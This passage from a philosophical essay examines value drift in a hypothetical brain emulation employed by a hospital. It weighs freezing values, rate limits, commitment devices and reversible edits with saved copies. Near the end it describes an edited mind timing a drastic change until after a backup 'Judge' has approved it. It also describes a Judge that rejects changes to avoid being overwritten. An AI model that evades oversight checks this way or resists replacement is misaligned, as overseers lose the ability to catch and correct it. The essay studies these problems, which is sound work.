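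The comparison therefore depends on w. Pettigrew argues that the decider owes future selves some weight because her choices affect them, and may owe past selves some if she is benefiting from their sacrifices. He grants that this permits many different weightings. He also thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the decider.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects to this last idea with a pair of cases. Fernando, who comes from Pettigrew's book, can sign up to a pension scheme that will irrevocably give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he favours the closer self, he should sign, which seems right. Burri's Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer the charity later,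 so by the same rule she should lock in the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give the retired Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better. Pettigrew's approach can accommodate that, but only if someone can already say which values are better.

Emulation makes the weights even harder to choose. If every year of experience counts equally and Judith runs for a thousand years after her scan, her first 45 years get about 4% of the weight. If the weights depend on closeness instead, the Judith of the tenth century after the scan gets almost none, although she is the one who has to live then. An operator could also change the result by starting more copies of whichever Judith it agrees with.

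The average also treats the Judith who cares about pigs and the Judith who has hardened towards patients alike, giving each her share. It is a fair way to settle disputes between selves who all have a reasonable claim, but it can't show which self has a bad claim.

### Standards that Judith could fail

To compare the two costs, we need a standard by which Judith can be wrong even when she is sincere and lucid, whichever version of her we consider. One such standard, still tied to her, is what she would conclude after reflection. Judith at 45 cares about fairness, but she might admit that she has never thought hard about why a patient's pain should count and a pig's should not. If she would change her mind after thinking it through, then by this standard she is already falling short of her own values.

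People often judge the past this way. Another commenter on Nesov's essay pointed out that his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, but said they would probably have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. He thinks his values are better informed than theirs, not just different.

It is hard to say what counts as reflecting well, and whether two careful ways of reflecting would lead Judith to the same values. She might also start from premises so bad that careful thought would only make her more consistent. Someone who believes in moral truth can say that even a perfectly reflective Judith would then be mistaken.

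Moral truth is the most demanding of the four standards and the hardest to apply. By this standard, the magistrate of 1800, the frozen Judith and the hardened Judith can all be wrong, regardless of which came first. But nobody can check moral truth directly. Many philosophers doubt that it exists, and the rest would still disagree about what it is. An operator who claims to know it has an excuse to edit Judith to agree. In practice, a realist has to treat somebody's reflection as evidence of the truth, so the last two standards will often support the same policy, but they diverge when reflection itself goes wrong.

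### Is drift a loss at all?

Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, argues that people who dread drift in new kinds of mind are asking for stable values, which no generation has ever had. Human values have always changed, he says, and have changed faster whenever human capacities grew faster. Lifespans haven't shortened to match, so people now live long enough to dislike the values of younger and more powerful generations.

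Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) assumes that human beings are culturally very plastic, that their cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right about all three, our descendants will soon have values foreign to ours even if nobody builds an AI. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* reports a debate in which Hanson explains past drift as adaptation. Foragers' values gave way to farmers', and growing wealth has partly brought the foragers' values back. His opponent, Katja, distinguishes between kinds of value. She doesn't mind if the foods she enjoys change, but she wants to go on valuing food that she enjoys.

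Speed doesn't trouble Hanson much either. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) reviews a book which argues that powerful AI would end up with alien goals and kill everyone. He complains that the argument would condemn any descendants whom training or selection had changed. Some people reply that AI might change faster, but he isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than the rate of events that the creatures themselves experience. By that reasoning, a thousand subjective years of change in Judith would be no worse for happening within one calendar year. But he leaves out that clock time matters in practice, because the people who might correct her live by it.

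Hanson would rely on rules instead of shared values. According to the seminar notes in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he argues that people keep the peace through norms and laws, and that this is probably more robust than trying to stop values from changing. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he wants our artificial descendants to be free to choose what they become.

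In *Value Deathism*, Nesov argues against accepting value drift, which Hanson had called "ok (if not ideal)". He compares this acceptance to the way people make peace with death. It is painful to believe that death is almost impossible to avoid, so they persuade themselves that it is good or that it isn't real. But something can be bad even if we can't prevent it. Nesov argues that if future agents have different values, the future will be worse by our values than it could have been. Gradual change can lead to the same outcome as sudden change, even though only the sudden change feels like a disaster.

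He is right that history can't make drift acceptable. Every generation has lost some of its values to the next, which is evidence that the loss is hard to prevent but not that it is harmless. But he measures the future by "our values", the standard in the first row of the table, and someone can accept that standard and still want change. One of his commenters agreed that drift is bad, strictly speaking, but said his own present values include a wish for future decisions to be made by people who have looked at what the future is like. If Judith at 45 has a wish like that, freezing her values goes against them from the start.

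The kind of change therefore matters. A reply under Hanson's 2025 essay compares drift to random alterations in an engine's blueprint, which will certainly ruin the engine, whereas changes by someone who understands engines may leave it working or improve it. Hanson's history of foragers and farmers doesn't separate these two kinds of change. He also no longer seems relaxed about drift in general. The interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* is about his more recent view that humanity has broken its process of cultural evolution and that the resulting drift threatens to end our civilisation.

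The hospital employs Judith's emulation because of Judith's values, so it has grounds to complain if those values change. It would have no such complaint against an ordinary descendant, since nobody gives a granddaughter control of a hospital's budget because her grandmother was fair.

### A small model

Arithmetic can show how much the comparison of the two costs depends on the kind of change. The model here and its numbers are invented for illustration.

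Let x be the distance between Judith's values and whichever standard we have chosen. At x = 0 she meets the standard, and x = 1 is a serious failing. If she is free to change, then after each step of her experience

x(next) = (1 − g)x + b + noise

Here g, the strength of moral learning, is the share of her remaining error that argument and experience remove in one step. A steady pull towards corruption, such as the comfort of caring less, is represented by b. The noise averages zero and has standard deviation s. Squaring x gives a cost that counts large errors more heavily and treats errors in either direction alike.

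If the hospital freezes her, x stays at its starting value x₀ and the cost is x₀² for ever. If it leaves her open, the cost settles at a level we can work out. Her average position m stops moving when m = (1 − g)m + b, so m = b/g. The variance v stops growing when v = (1 − g)²v + s², so v = s²/(2g − g²). The expected squared error in the long run is the square of the average plus the variance:

(b/g)² + s²/(2g − g²)

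With x₀ = 1, freezing costs 1, and openness costs the following:

| Learning (g) | Pull (b) | Noise (s) | Long-run cost of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | any above 0 | grows without limit |

When Judith loses 2% of her error per step and the noise is small, openness does much better than freezing. With three times as much noise it does much worse, and the two policies do equally well when s is just under 0.2. The third row has no noise, but the pull of 0.03 is stronger than the 0.02 that learning removes in the first step, so she moves away from the standard and settles at x = 1.5.

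In the last row, her values change at random, with no learning or corruption. After n steps the expected cost is x₀² + ns², which is always more than the x₀² cost of freezing them. A mind whose values change at random does better frozen, on average, however bad its starting values are, so the case for openness depends on moral learning.

Williams's arguments for widespread moral error raise x₀, and with it the cost of freezing. If x₀ were 2, freezing would cost 4, and openness would cost less in each of the first three rows. If x₀ were 0.5, freezing would cost 0.25, roughly the same as openness even in the first row. But we can't tell whether g is above zero from his arguments or from the long-term studies of people's values, since the studies measure how far values move and not whether they get better.

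All of these numbers depend on which standard we choose. If we measure Judith by her own values at 45, then x₀ is zero, or close to it if she sometimes falls short of her own ideals. Freezing then does almost no harm, and openness can only do worse. If we measure each later Judith by her own values, x is always about zero and the model can't distinguish the two policies. Only the standards of reflection and moral truth allow both a large x₀ and a g above zero, so the comparison depends on evidence about Judith and her surroundings only if we use one of those two.

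The averages also hide how much the outcomes vary. In the first row, if the noise follows a bell curve, an open Judith is still worse than the frozen one a little under 5% of the time. In the second, where openness does worse on average, she is better than the frozen one about half the time. Someone who mainly fears disasters would give rare large errors more weight than squaring does.

The model simplifies in several ways that matter. It doesn't account for a person having many values, which can move in different directions at once. It holds g, b and s constant, but a corrupted Judith would probably also become worse at learning, just as Gandhi's pills weakened his wish to refuse more of them. It also holds the standard fixed, but a frozen Judith may fit the world less well each decade, so that her x grows with no change in her mind. It leaves out any harm that resets might do to the copies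 themselves, and it assumes that the freeze works perfectly and that the hospital makes a single, permanent choice.

### Keeping the choice open

A hospital that can decide later may do better than either permanent policy. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer can build on wild land now or wait. She can still build next year if she waits, but she can't get the wilderness back once she has built. They showed that when better information may arrive in the meantime, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, so building now isn't necessarily the best choice even if it looks good on average.

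Suppose the hospital can't reverse a decision to open Judith's values to change, perhaps because a corrupted Judith would talk everyone out of it. (Whether a saved copy would solve this is a separate question.) Openness is equally likely to teach her, which is worth +10, or corrupt her, which is worth −6. Opening her now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average, while freezing her permanently is worth 0. But the hospital could also freeze her temporarily, find out at a loss of 1 whether openness tends to teach or corrupt emulations like her, and open her only if it tends to teach them. That is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average, which is better than opening her now or freezing her permanently.

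Freezing values now and reconsidering them later helps only if someone keeps learning in the meantime. If every emulation is frozen and nobody outside is arguing about pigs, the hospital will know no more in ten years than it does today, and it will have accepted the drawbacks of delay for no benefit.

Somebody also has to be able and willing to end the freeze. Let p be the chance that such a person is there when good news comes. Waiting is then worth 5p − 1, which beats opening Judith now only if p is above 0.6. To be able, the person needs an intact file, a machine that can run it, and the authority to give the order. But they can lose the will to act even while the file stays intact. Parfit's Russian left his wife able to revoke the document, then asked for a promise that would make her unwilling. A hospital that saves money because Judith is strict may never judge the news good enough.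 If the owners leave the decision to the stored Judith, she will listen to the argument about pigs and vote to stay as she is.

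## Does limiting the rate of change help?

A hospital could limit how fast Judith's values change, instead of freezing them or letting them change freely. If they can't change much in any one year, somebody may notice a bad change in time to stop it. How well this works depends on exactly what the hospital limits.

A *step limit* caps the size of each edit. A *rate limit* caps how much an emulation may change in a given time, whether through edits or experience. A *distance limit* caps how far it may ever move from a fixed starting point, such as the state the technicians scanned. Suppose the hospital measures change in points and sets the cap at one point. Under a step limit, Judith could move fifty points by making fifty edits, perhaps all in one week. The same change would take fifty years under a rate limit of one point a year, and she could never make it under a distance limit.

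### Small steps add up

Limiting the size of each update does little on its own. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn through memory, proves a bound on how much such a system's behavior can change over a series of small updates. Let κ be the most that one update may change the system's choices in a given situation, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. After K updates, the probability of any kind of action can have shifted by at most K√(κ/2). With κ = 0.0002, that is one percentage point per update, so after a hundred updates the bound allows any shift. The bound also covers only one situation at a time, and the limit does not prevent small harmful changes.

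The theorem that self-editing agents keep their goals applied only to agents that choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out what can happen to an agent whose choices each fall short of the best one by up to a small amount ε. They measured its drift by how much future value it loses, judged by its original goals. In the worst case, the loss after t steps grows to about

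ε/γ^(t−1)

until the agent has nothing left to lose. Here γ is the discount factor, as before. An agent that discounts barely minds a disaster far in the future, so a tiny permitted error today leaves room for a large loss later. Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is a ten-thousandth of everything the agent could gain. It could then lose everything after about 920 steps, and making ε ten times smaller would delay this by only about 230 steps.

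This is a worst case, not a forecast. In Tětek and colleagues' model, an agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs about the world does not get steadily worse. But they also suggest that even a limited ability to edit oneself might become almost unlimited over a long enough time. If so, keeping each change small may not prevent large changes in the long run.

### What is a point of change?

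The hospital also needs a way to measure change. It could give the old and new Judith the same 200 hardship appeals and compare their decisions. If they disagree on four, she has changed by 2%. This is better than counting altered connections in her brain, because learning a new insurance code might alter millions of them, while losing her conscience might alter only a few thousand.

That average can hide a serious change. Perhaps all four cases involved a bribe and the new Judith took it every time. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on websites that keep changing, avoids this problem by defining a "drift budget" for the agents' surroundings. The budget is the largest change in reward in any situation from one round to the next, added up over all the rounds. A similar budget for Judith would register the bribes in full. But it would also register any harmless oddity in a case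 that never comes up, and testers can find the maximum only among the cases they think to try, so her conversion about pigs would score zero if none of the 200 appeals mentioned an animal.

A budget of this kind adds up every change, including those later reversed. If Judith becomes three points harsher over a bad winter and recovers in spring, she has used six points of her budget and is back where she began. A strict yearly budget might then block a change she needed to make in the summer. A limit on how far she can move from her starting values would allow that change, but it would also let her swing back and forth indefinitely within the permitted range.

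None of these measures distinguishes corruption from moral learning. The value lost, as measured by the original goals, comes closest to showing whether a change is good or bad, but it counts every departure from those goals as a loss.

### Whose year?

A limit of one point a year must also specify whether the year is measured in calendar time or in the emulation's own experience. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload sentenced to four years in prison. If it runs a thousand times faster than a brain, four calendar years would feel like millennia, while four years of its own experience would pass in a couple of days. They propose, without arguing for it, that when the duration of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts.

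It seems right for a punishment, but a rate limit has a different purpose. If the hospital wants to give outsiders time to react, it should set the limit in calendar time, since at a thousand times human speed, one point per experienced year is a thousand points per calendar year. If the aim is to let Judith get used to one change before she makes another, experienced time is the better measure. A limit of one point per calendar year would make her wait a thousand experienced years for each point, which for her is close to a freeze.

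The hospital could impose both limits. The stricter one would be the calendar limit for an emulation running faster than a human brain, and the limit on experience for one running slower.

### The same destination, later

Even with a good measure and a suitable clock, slowing Judith down may only postpone the result. In the earlier model of her distance x from a chosen standard, learning removes a share g of her error at each step, a pull b draws her towards corruption, and random noise has standard deviation s. If a rate limit slows everything in her mind to a tenth of its pace, g and b fall to a tenth of their original values. So does the noise variance s², because the variances of independent random pushes add up over time.

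Her average position in the long run was b/g. It is now (b/10)/(g/10), which is the same number. The long-run variance was s²/(2g − g²), and it becomes

(s²/10)/(2g/10 − g²/100) = s²/(2g − g²/10)

With g = 0.02 and s = 0.1, the variance falls from 0.253 to 0.250. The next table leaves out the noise and sets g = 0.02 and b = 0.03, so corruption is the stronger effect. Judith starts at 1, and higher numbers are worse.

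| Steps | x without a limit | x at a tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 2,000 | 1.50 | 1.49 |

The slowed Judith looks much safer for the first hundred steps, but she ends up just as bad. If learning were the stronger effect instead, the limit would delay her improvement in the same way.

One form of slowing does improve the outcome. Suppose just as much happens to Judith at each step, but every event moves her a tenth as far. The standard deviation of the noise then falls tenfold, its variance falls a hundredfold, and the long-run variance drops from 0.253 to 0.025. Her values come to reflect the average of many experiences, so a week of dishonest patients matters less. But averaging can't remove a steady pull, and b/g doesn't change. If bias is the main danger in self-editing, this kind of slowing reduces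 only the lesser one, noise.

An actual cap would also slow some changes more than others, because it affects only those fast enough to reach it. A cap of 2% wouldn't slow Judith if she dulled her distress by 1% per edit, but it would if an argument about pigs convinced her in one afternoon. If moral learning tends to come in jumps and corruption in small steps, a cap weakens g more than b, which makes her long-run position worse. With b at 0.015, for example, halving g from 0.02 to 0.01 moves that position from 0.75 to 1.5. A cap could instead weaken b more, since a person can also corrupt herself in one evening with a single large edit. Nobody knows which pattern would be more common in emulations.

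A distance limit does change where the values can end up. If Judith starts with an error of 1 and may never move more than 0.5 from that point, her error stays between 0.5 and 1.5. On the squared scale, her cost stays between 0.25 and 2.25, compared with 1 if the hospital freezes her. The limit rules out the worst corruption but makes half of her original error permanent.

### What the extra time is for

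A rate limit averages out noise. Beyond that, it helps only if somebody uses the extra time or stops needing Judith before she has changed much.

The hospital could use the time to detect drift, but it would have to compare Judith with the original, not just with her previous year's self. Suppose she drifts by one point a year, and each test of her values has a typical error of two points. The difference between two tests then has a typical error of about 2.8 points, so testers who compare her with last year's Judith will probably miss the change every year. If they compare her with the original after ten years, the difference is ten points, which is hard to miss. Slowing her drift tenfold gives them ten times as many yearly tests before she has moved the same distance, and they can average the results. They lose that advantage if they respond to slower drift by testing less often.

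Detecting a change is useful only if outsiders can act on it. If the hospital's board needs 60 days to notice a problem, argue about it and intervene, and can tolerate three points of change, the limit should be no more than a twentieth of a point per calendar day. With no limit, and at a thousand times human speed, Judith would live through about 164 years in those 60 days.

The limit may also slow the change enough for a short job. If the hospital needs Judith for only 50 steps, she finishes at 1.05 with the limit and 1.32 without it, as the table shows, and what would have happened at step 2,000 doesn't matter. This works only if she stops at step 50, and an owner who is pleased with her will be tempted to renew the job.

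### Gandhi's fence

Gandhi accepts a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He needs a limit on the total change in his values that he will still obey after several pills. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that he commit in advance to a stopping point, for example by swearing an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

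The fence needs to be conspicuous, because a later self can always propose another one nearby. A computer-game player who keeps giving himself ten more minutes would do better to commit to stopping at midnight than at 12:10. If he sees midnight as the only credible stopping point, he will expect to play all night unless he stops then, and that may frighten him into switching off the computer. Similarly, Gandhi at 95% will want to build a new fence at 90%, and the fence at 95% will hold only if he sees that the new one would be no firmer.

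The friend's threat also has to be big enough to deter Gandhi. At 95%, he is willing to consider five more pills, worth five million dollars, so losing his possessions must seem worse to him than forgoing that money. He must also still value them after taking the pills. If he had staked his reputation for gentleness instead, he would mind losing it less with each pill.

One objection is that Gandhi shouldn't need a fence. He can foresee that the 95% Gandhi will make the same bargain he did, and so will the next, so he should treat the whole slope as one decision and refuse the first pill. This is good advice if no fence will hold. If one might, refusing gives up money that could save lives to avoid a change hardly anyone would notice. Because Gandhi can foresee the whole slope, he can work out how reliable the fence has to be. Suppose he values the first five pills at 5 and would count a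 slide all the way down as a loss of 1,000. Taking them is worthwhile if the fence's chance of failing is below 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

Legislatures face a similar choice. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes how voters may ignore a series of changes because each is small, and how one law can alter people's attitudes to the next. People who fear this may oppose a good first step. Volokh suggests that a firm constitutional right can make small restrictions easier to accept, because voters worry less about where they will lead. A reliable limit on later changes could likewise let Judith make a few useful edits that she would otherwise be wise to refuse.

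Another objection is that a binding rule protects what the earlier self wanted done, but not the values behind it. The rule also punishes a later self who has changed, which gives him a reason to resent the person who made it. Defenders reply that people strengthen a value by acting on it, so following the rule helps preserve the value. That is plausible for habits, but the objection still has some force.

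A fence works much better against edits than against changes that come from experience. Gandhi changes only by taking pills, so a fence around the pills keeps him as he is. A ban on editing her own distress would work the same way for Judith. But she might also harden through ten years of refusing people treatment, and a penalty for hardening would punish her for a change she didn't choose and may not know how to reverse.

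### Who holds her to it?

The fence is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered how such rules could be enforced and by whom. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he points out that the law gives people almost no help in binding themselves. "One may not contract with himself," because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. A clinic can't hold a dieter who asks to leave, even if he begged it to when he arrived. Dr Jekyll can ask to be locked up, but his keepers have to release him when Mr Hyde asks to get out.

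People get around this with physical obstacles, like an alarm clock on the far side of the room. Judith's operator could build a much stronger obstacle into the software, so that the editing tools stop working at the limit. But if Judith holds the key, she can remove the limit whenever she likes, so somebody else has to hold it.

Schelling observes that a keeper needs an interest in enforcing the rule. If he vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, nobody has a reason to check. The army holds recruits to their contracts because it wants soldiers, and some people enlist partly for the discipline. The hospital also has an interest in enforcing Judith's limit, but not quite the one she had when she agreed to it. It will readily stop her from becoming more generous, but may overlook it if she becomes stricter and saves money. Her patients would be better keepers against her becoming stricter,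 though they might go easy on her if she became too generous.

The law often relies on compulsory delay, such as two readings of a bill. Schelling notes that this mainly guards against an impulsive self who is in charge long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the delay. A month's waiting period would protect Judith from an edit she wanted only because of one terrible afternoon. It would not stop her if she had hardened permanently, since she would still want the edit a month later. The waiting period would also have to run on her own clock, because at high speed she could live through a bad decade in a single calendar day.

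Schelling regards the lack of legal help as a gap, but he lists several dangers in filling it. The wrong self may act first and bind the better one. Someone who has sworn off smoking may later have a good reason to start again, such as a terminal illness. Emergencies come up that nobody planned for. Employers and judges may also demand "voluntary" commitments. A hospital could do the same by refusing to start a copy of Judith until she accepts a limit. Schelling tends to think these dangers are smallest when enforcement doesn't depend on the government, and he recommends cautious experiments.

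One of his suggestions is that if a person under a binding contract screams for release, an inspector should find out why, and the contract should stand if the person only wants a cigarette. This would suit an emulation well, since Judith's keeper could be obliged to hear her reasons before refusing to raise her limit. But the keeper would need some standard for judging those reasons, and a keeper who shared all of Judith's blind spots would reject the argument about pigs too.

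### Tighten or loosen?

The limit on an emulation's rate of change could start loose and tighten over time. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a society could become stable in a similar way. The society might at first invest in just enough stability for a few decades, then for a few hundred years, and grow less willing to change as it thinks more and becomes more confident in its values. It wouldn't have to decide at the start what to keep, or wait for perfect technology.

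This schedule allows the most learning while a mind still has the most to learn. But Judith's confidence may grow whether or not her values improve, since later selves tend to approve of themselves. If she hardens in the first decade and feels surer in the second, the schedule will make her hardened values more difficult to change. Someone else would have to judge when her confidence was justified. The limit would also be loosest at the beginning, when people know least about what an edit does.

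The alternative is to start with a strict limit and loosen it as editing becomes better understood. In the earlier example, 500 edits gave Judith a 39% chance of at least one that seriously damaged her values without anyone noticing. If research halves the risk per edit every ten years and she waits thirty years before making the same edits, that chance falls to about 6%, but her mistakes about pigs last thirty years longer. As with any temporary freeze, waiting helps only if research continues, and that research requires testing edits on some mind.

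The hospital could use both schedules, each for a different kind of change. A limit that starts strict and loosens suits direct edits, because nobody yet knows what they do. The effects of ordinary experience and argument are more familiar, and the doubt is about which values deserve to last, so a limit that starts loose and tightens suits those changes. On the day of the scan, Judith would be free to argue with anyone she liked but not to edit her own distress.

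## Does keeping a saved copy make an edit reversible?

Banning Judith from editing her own distress would protect her from one kind of mistake, but it would also stop anyone from finding out whether a mild version of the edit does harm. The hospital might let her try it if it could always restore her earlier state. A *reversible edit* is a change made with a saved earlier state and a rule for going back to it. Saving the state is easy for an operator who can keep a file intact for a billion years, but the rule is harder because somebody has to compare two versions of Judith and decide which should continue.

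### One edit from start to finish

Suppose Judith wants to feel 10% less distress when she refuses people treatment. On Monday, the operator saves her state and pauses her. It then starts a copy from the saved file, edits the copy, and watches it for a month. Testers give the edited Judith the 200 hardship appeals that the unedited one has already decided. They also stage situations of the kind Shulman suggests for checking an emulation's loyalties. For example, a patient's brother might offer her money. At the end of the month, the hospital compares the two Judiths and either adopts the edited one or goes back to the paused one.

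Something similar happened to a living person by accident. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate a part of his brain involved in reward. About six months later he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. For years afterwards he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash and gave up the Rolling Stones, whom he had preferred for decades. But whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

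Mr. B.'s preference came and went with a change to his brain, although he is only one patient and a taste in music is not a moral value. He never tired of Cash while the current was on and apparently didn't miss him when it was off. If asked in each condition which taste he should keep, he might well have given different answers.

### How much a trial helps

Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of corrupting Judith's values, and the risks are independent. Without trials, the chance that at least one of 100 edits corrupts them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a trial catches nine in ten corrupting edits, each edit has only a 0.1% chance of corrupting them undetected. The chance over 100 edits then falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

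The operator could run every trial twice, on two copies. If the second trial independently caught nine in ten of the corruptions that the first missed, the chance would fall to about 1%. But the two trials would share many errors. If the first trial missed a corruption because it takes ten years to show, or because none of the 200 appeals would reveal it, the second will miss it too. A longer trial or a different set of tests would probably help more than a repeat.

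Owners will also want to keep trials short. Shulman warns that competition could force everyone to adopt alterations that make emulations more productive but risk insanity or changed values.

### Restoring the file or undoing the edit

The operator can go back in two ways. It can restore Monday's file, which brings back exactly the earlier Judith, but she will know nothing about the month since. Or it can undo the edit in the running copy by turning her distress back up. She will then remember both conditions, but she may not be quite the same as she was on Monday morning.

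Doctors who use deep brain stimulation, the treatment Mr. B. had, can only do the second. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) defends a qualified version of the common claim that the treatment is reversible. He distinguishes temporary changes from those that someone can end at will. A cold is temporary, but the sufferer can't choose when it stops. Pugh calls the ability to end a change at will "full-blooded" reversibility, and he thinks many effects of stimulation have it in the short term.

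Other effects of brain stimulation can remain after it is switched off. Inserting the electrodes can damage a little tissue. Some patients who had received stimulation for movement disorders for more than four and a half years kept some of the benefit after it stopped, possibly because their brains had reorganised. An earlier study found no such lasting effect after six months. If an emulated brain adapts to its edits in a similar way, restoring the original setting may not give Judith her old conscience back after years of dulled distress, though Monday's file would still contain it.

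But the memories that a restored file lacks can be valuable. Pugh discusses a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move acceptably but made him manic. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* adds that he was 62, that medication could not control the mania, and that he was not considered competent to decide while the device was on. With it off, he was competent but severely disabled. He was in that state when he had to choose between a nursing home with a clear mind and a psychiatric ward with mania and better movement, and he chose to have the device on.

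He made the choice in his unedited state, but he knew both conditions from experience. A Judith restored from Monday's file would know the edited condition only from a report. The operator could combine the two methods by undoing the edit in the running copy, asking her what she now thinks of the edit, and restoring Monday's file only if she is against it or seems to have changed in other ways.

### Choices whose value she can't know beforehand

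*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, explains why it matters whether the person deciding has lived through the change. Her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which you could not have learned any other way, and changes what you care about. In her invented example, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you have to try it to understand. Her main real example is having a first child.

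People often make such choices by imagining how each life would feel. Paul argues that they can't do so here, because they don't know what one of the lives is like or what they will want once they are living it. In a short piece for Oxford University Press, she adds that they can't rationally refuse Dracula on this basis either. So the hospital isn't being neutral if it blocks an edit because Judith can't know what it would be like.

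Several philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling provides some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Kind thinks someone with enough imagination could use babysitting as a starting point for imagining it. But Moss argues that you may not be able to infer your own chances even from good statistics about other parents, because you may belong to a group with different odds.

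Emulation nearly removes Moss's difficulty, because a copy started from this morning's file has no hidden trait that Judith lacks. If a hundred edited copies all find that they sleep better, she probably would too.

Judith should be more careful about the edited copies' approval. Paul's would-be vampire worries that Dracula's kiss has twisted the desires of everyone who recommends it, and an edit that removes guilt will likewise tend to produce copies who are glad the guilt is gone. Judith can't settle the matter by having the edit herself, because she would then be one more edited copy. *The Paradox of Empathy* (Paul 2021) describes a general version of this problem. We should be open to new evidence, but some ways of opening ourselves to it might corrupt the mind that has to assess it.

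Paul says we can simply try something new if it is easy to undo, like an unfamiliar food, but that some choices only look reversible because nobody can erase the experience. Restoring the copy of Judith saved on Monday does erase the experience of the edit, but it also erases everything she learned by trying it.

The hospital has an easier decision than Judith. It mainly wants to know how she will treat patients, and her rulings on the 200 appeals are evidence of that even if nobody knows how it feels to be her. Paul's problem is about Judith's own choice of what kind of mind to live in. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, also ask whether such a choice should depend only on the preferences a person has beforehand. If the edit is reversible, someone has to settle whether Judith as she was before the edit or as she is after it decides whether to keep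 it.

### Who decides?

Finney (1998) quotes a procedure that Doug Bailey, a participant in the same online discussion, proposed for people who edit their own minds. A gatekeeper program keeps a backup, called the Judge, and wakes it every 24 hours to examine the edited self. If the Judge approves, the edited self overwrites the backup and becomes the next Judge; otherwise, the backup overwrites the edited self. Finney suggests measuring the 24 hours in experienced time.

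This rule lets the earlier self decide, so it will more often block good changes than keep bad ones. Finney imagines someone who has drifted into a rigid outlook and could escape only through a mind-expanding experience, which his Judge would reject. The Judge also has a personal reason to say no, because if she approves, the gatekeeper overwrites her. Finney thinks people who see this as death might throw away a good day's changes to go on living. He still thinks the scheme may be a good strategy in the long run, because a change worth making should still look attractive the next morning.

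If the edited self decides, the usual mistake is to keep bad changes, because later selves tend to approve of themselves.

We can compare the rules using invented numbers. Suppose the edited self approves 95% of good changes and 90% of bad ones. The earlier self finds both kinds strange, so it approves only 30% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An outside panel approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Suppose also that all these verdicts are independent.

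| Rule | Good changes blocked | Bad changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Edited self decides | 5% | 90% |
| Earlier self decides | 70% | 10% |
| Both must agree to adopt | 72% | 9% |
| Edit lapses unless the edited self renews it three times | 14% | 73% |
| Outside panel decides | 30% | 30% |

Requiring both selves to agree to keep an edit gives almost the same result as letting the earlier self decide, because the edited self rarely objects. Her veto matters mainly when the edit has made her unhappy in a way that the earlier Judith can't see. The result is very different if both must agree before the hospital goes back to the saved copy. Either self can then keep the edit, so the rule leaves 91% of bad changes in place and blocks less than 4% of good ones.

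Under a lapse rule, the operator automatically restores the earlier version unless somebody renews the edit. Mr. B.'s taste in music reverted in much the same way when his stimulator's batteries ran down. If the edited Judith can renew the edit, she will keep most bad changes, probably more than the table suggests, because someone who approves of herself one month will usually do so the next. If the earlier Judith must renew it, the rule will mostly block good changes. Whoever decides, some good changes will also lapse because that person was too busy to renew them.

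An outside panel has no stake in being either Judith. In the table it makes both mistakes equally often, but a panel of the hospital's owners would be as biased towards strictness here as in enforcing a rate limit.

Lorrey (1998) suggested a way to choose which edits to keep without a judge. The original sets goals in advance, then puts several copies of itself into a closed world where they edit themselves and compete. When one of them reaches the goals, the original overwrites itself with that copy. This rule would keep bad changes that the goals don't cover and block good changes to the goals. If Judith's goal were to clear the backlog of appeals, a copy who had stopped reading them carefully might win.

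### An edited self who plans ahead

Bailey (1998) soon found a flaw in his own scheme, which he described in *Re: Mind Survival Strategies*. If the edited self wants to make a drastic change but expects the Judge to reject it, she can wait until the Judge has found nothing wrong and approved her. She then becomes the new reference point and can make the change safely.

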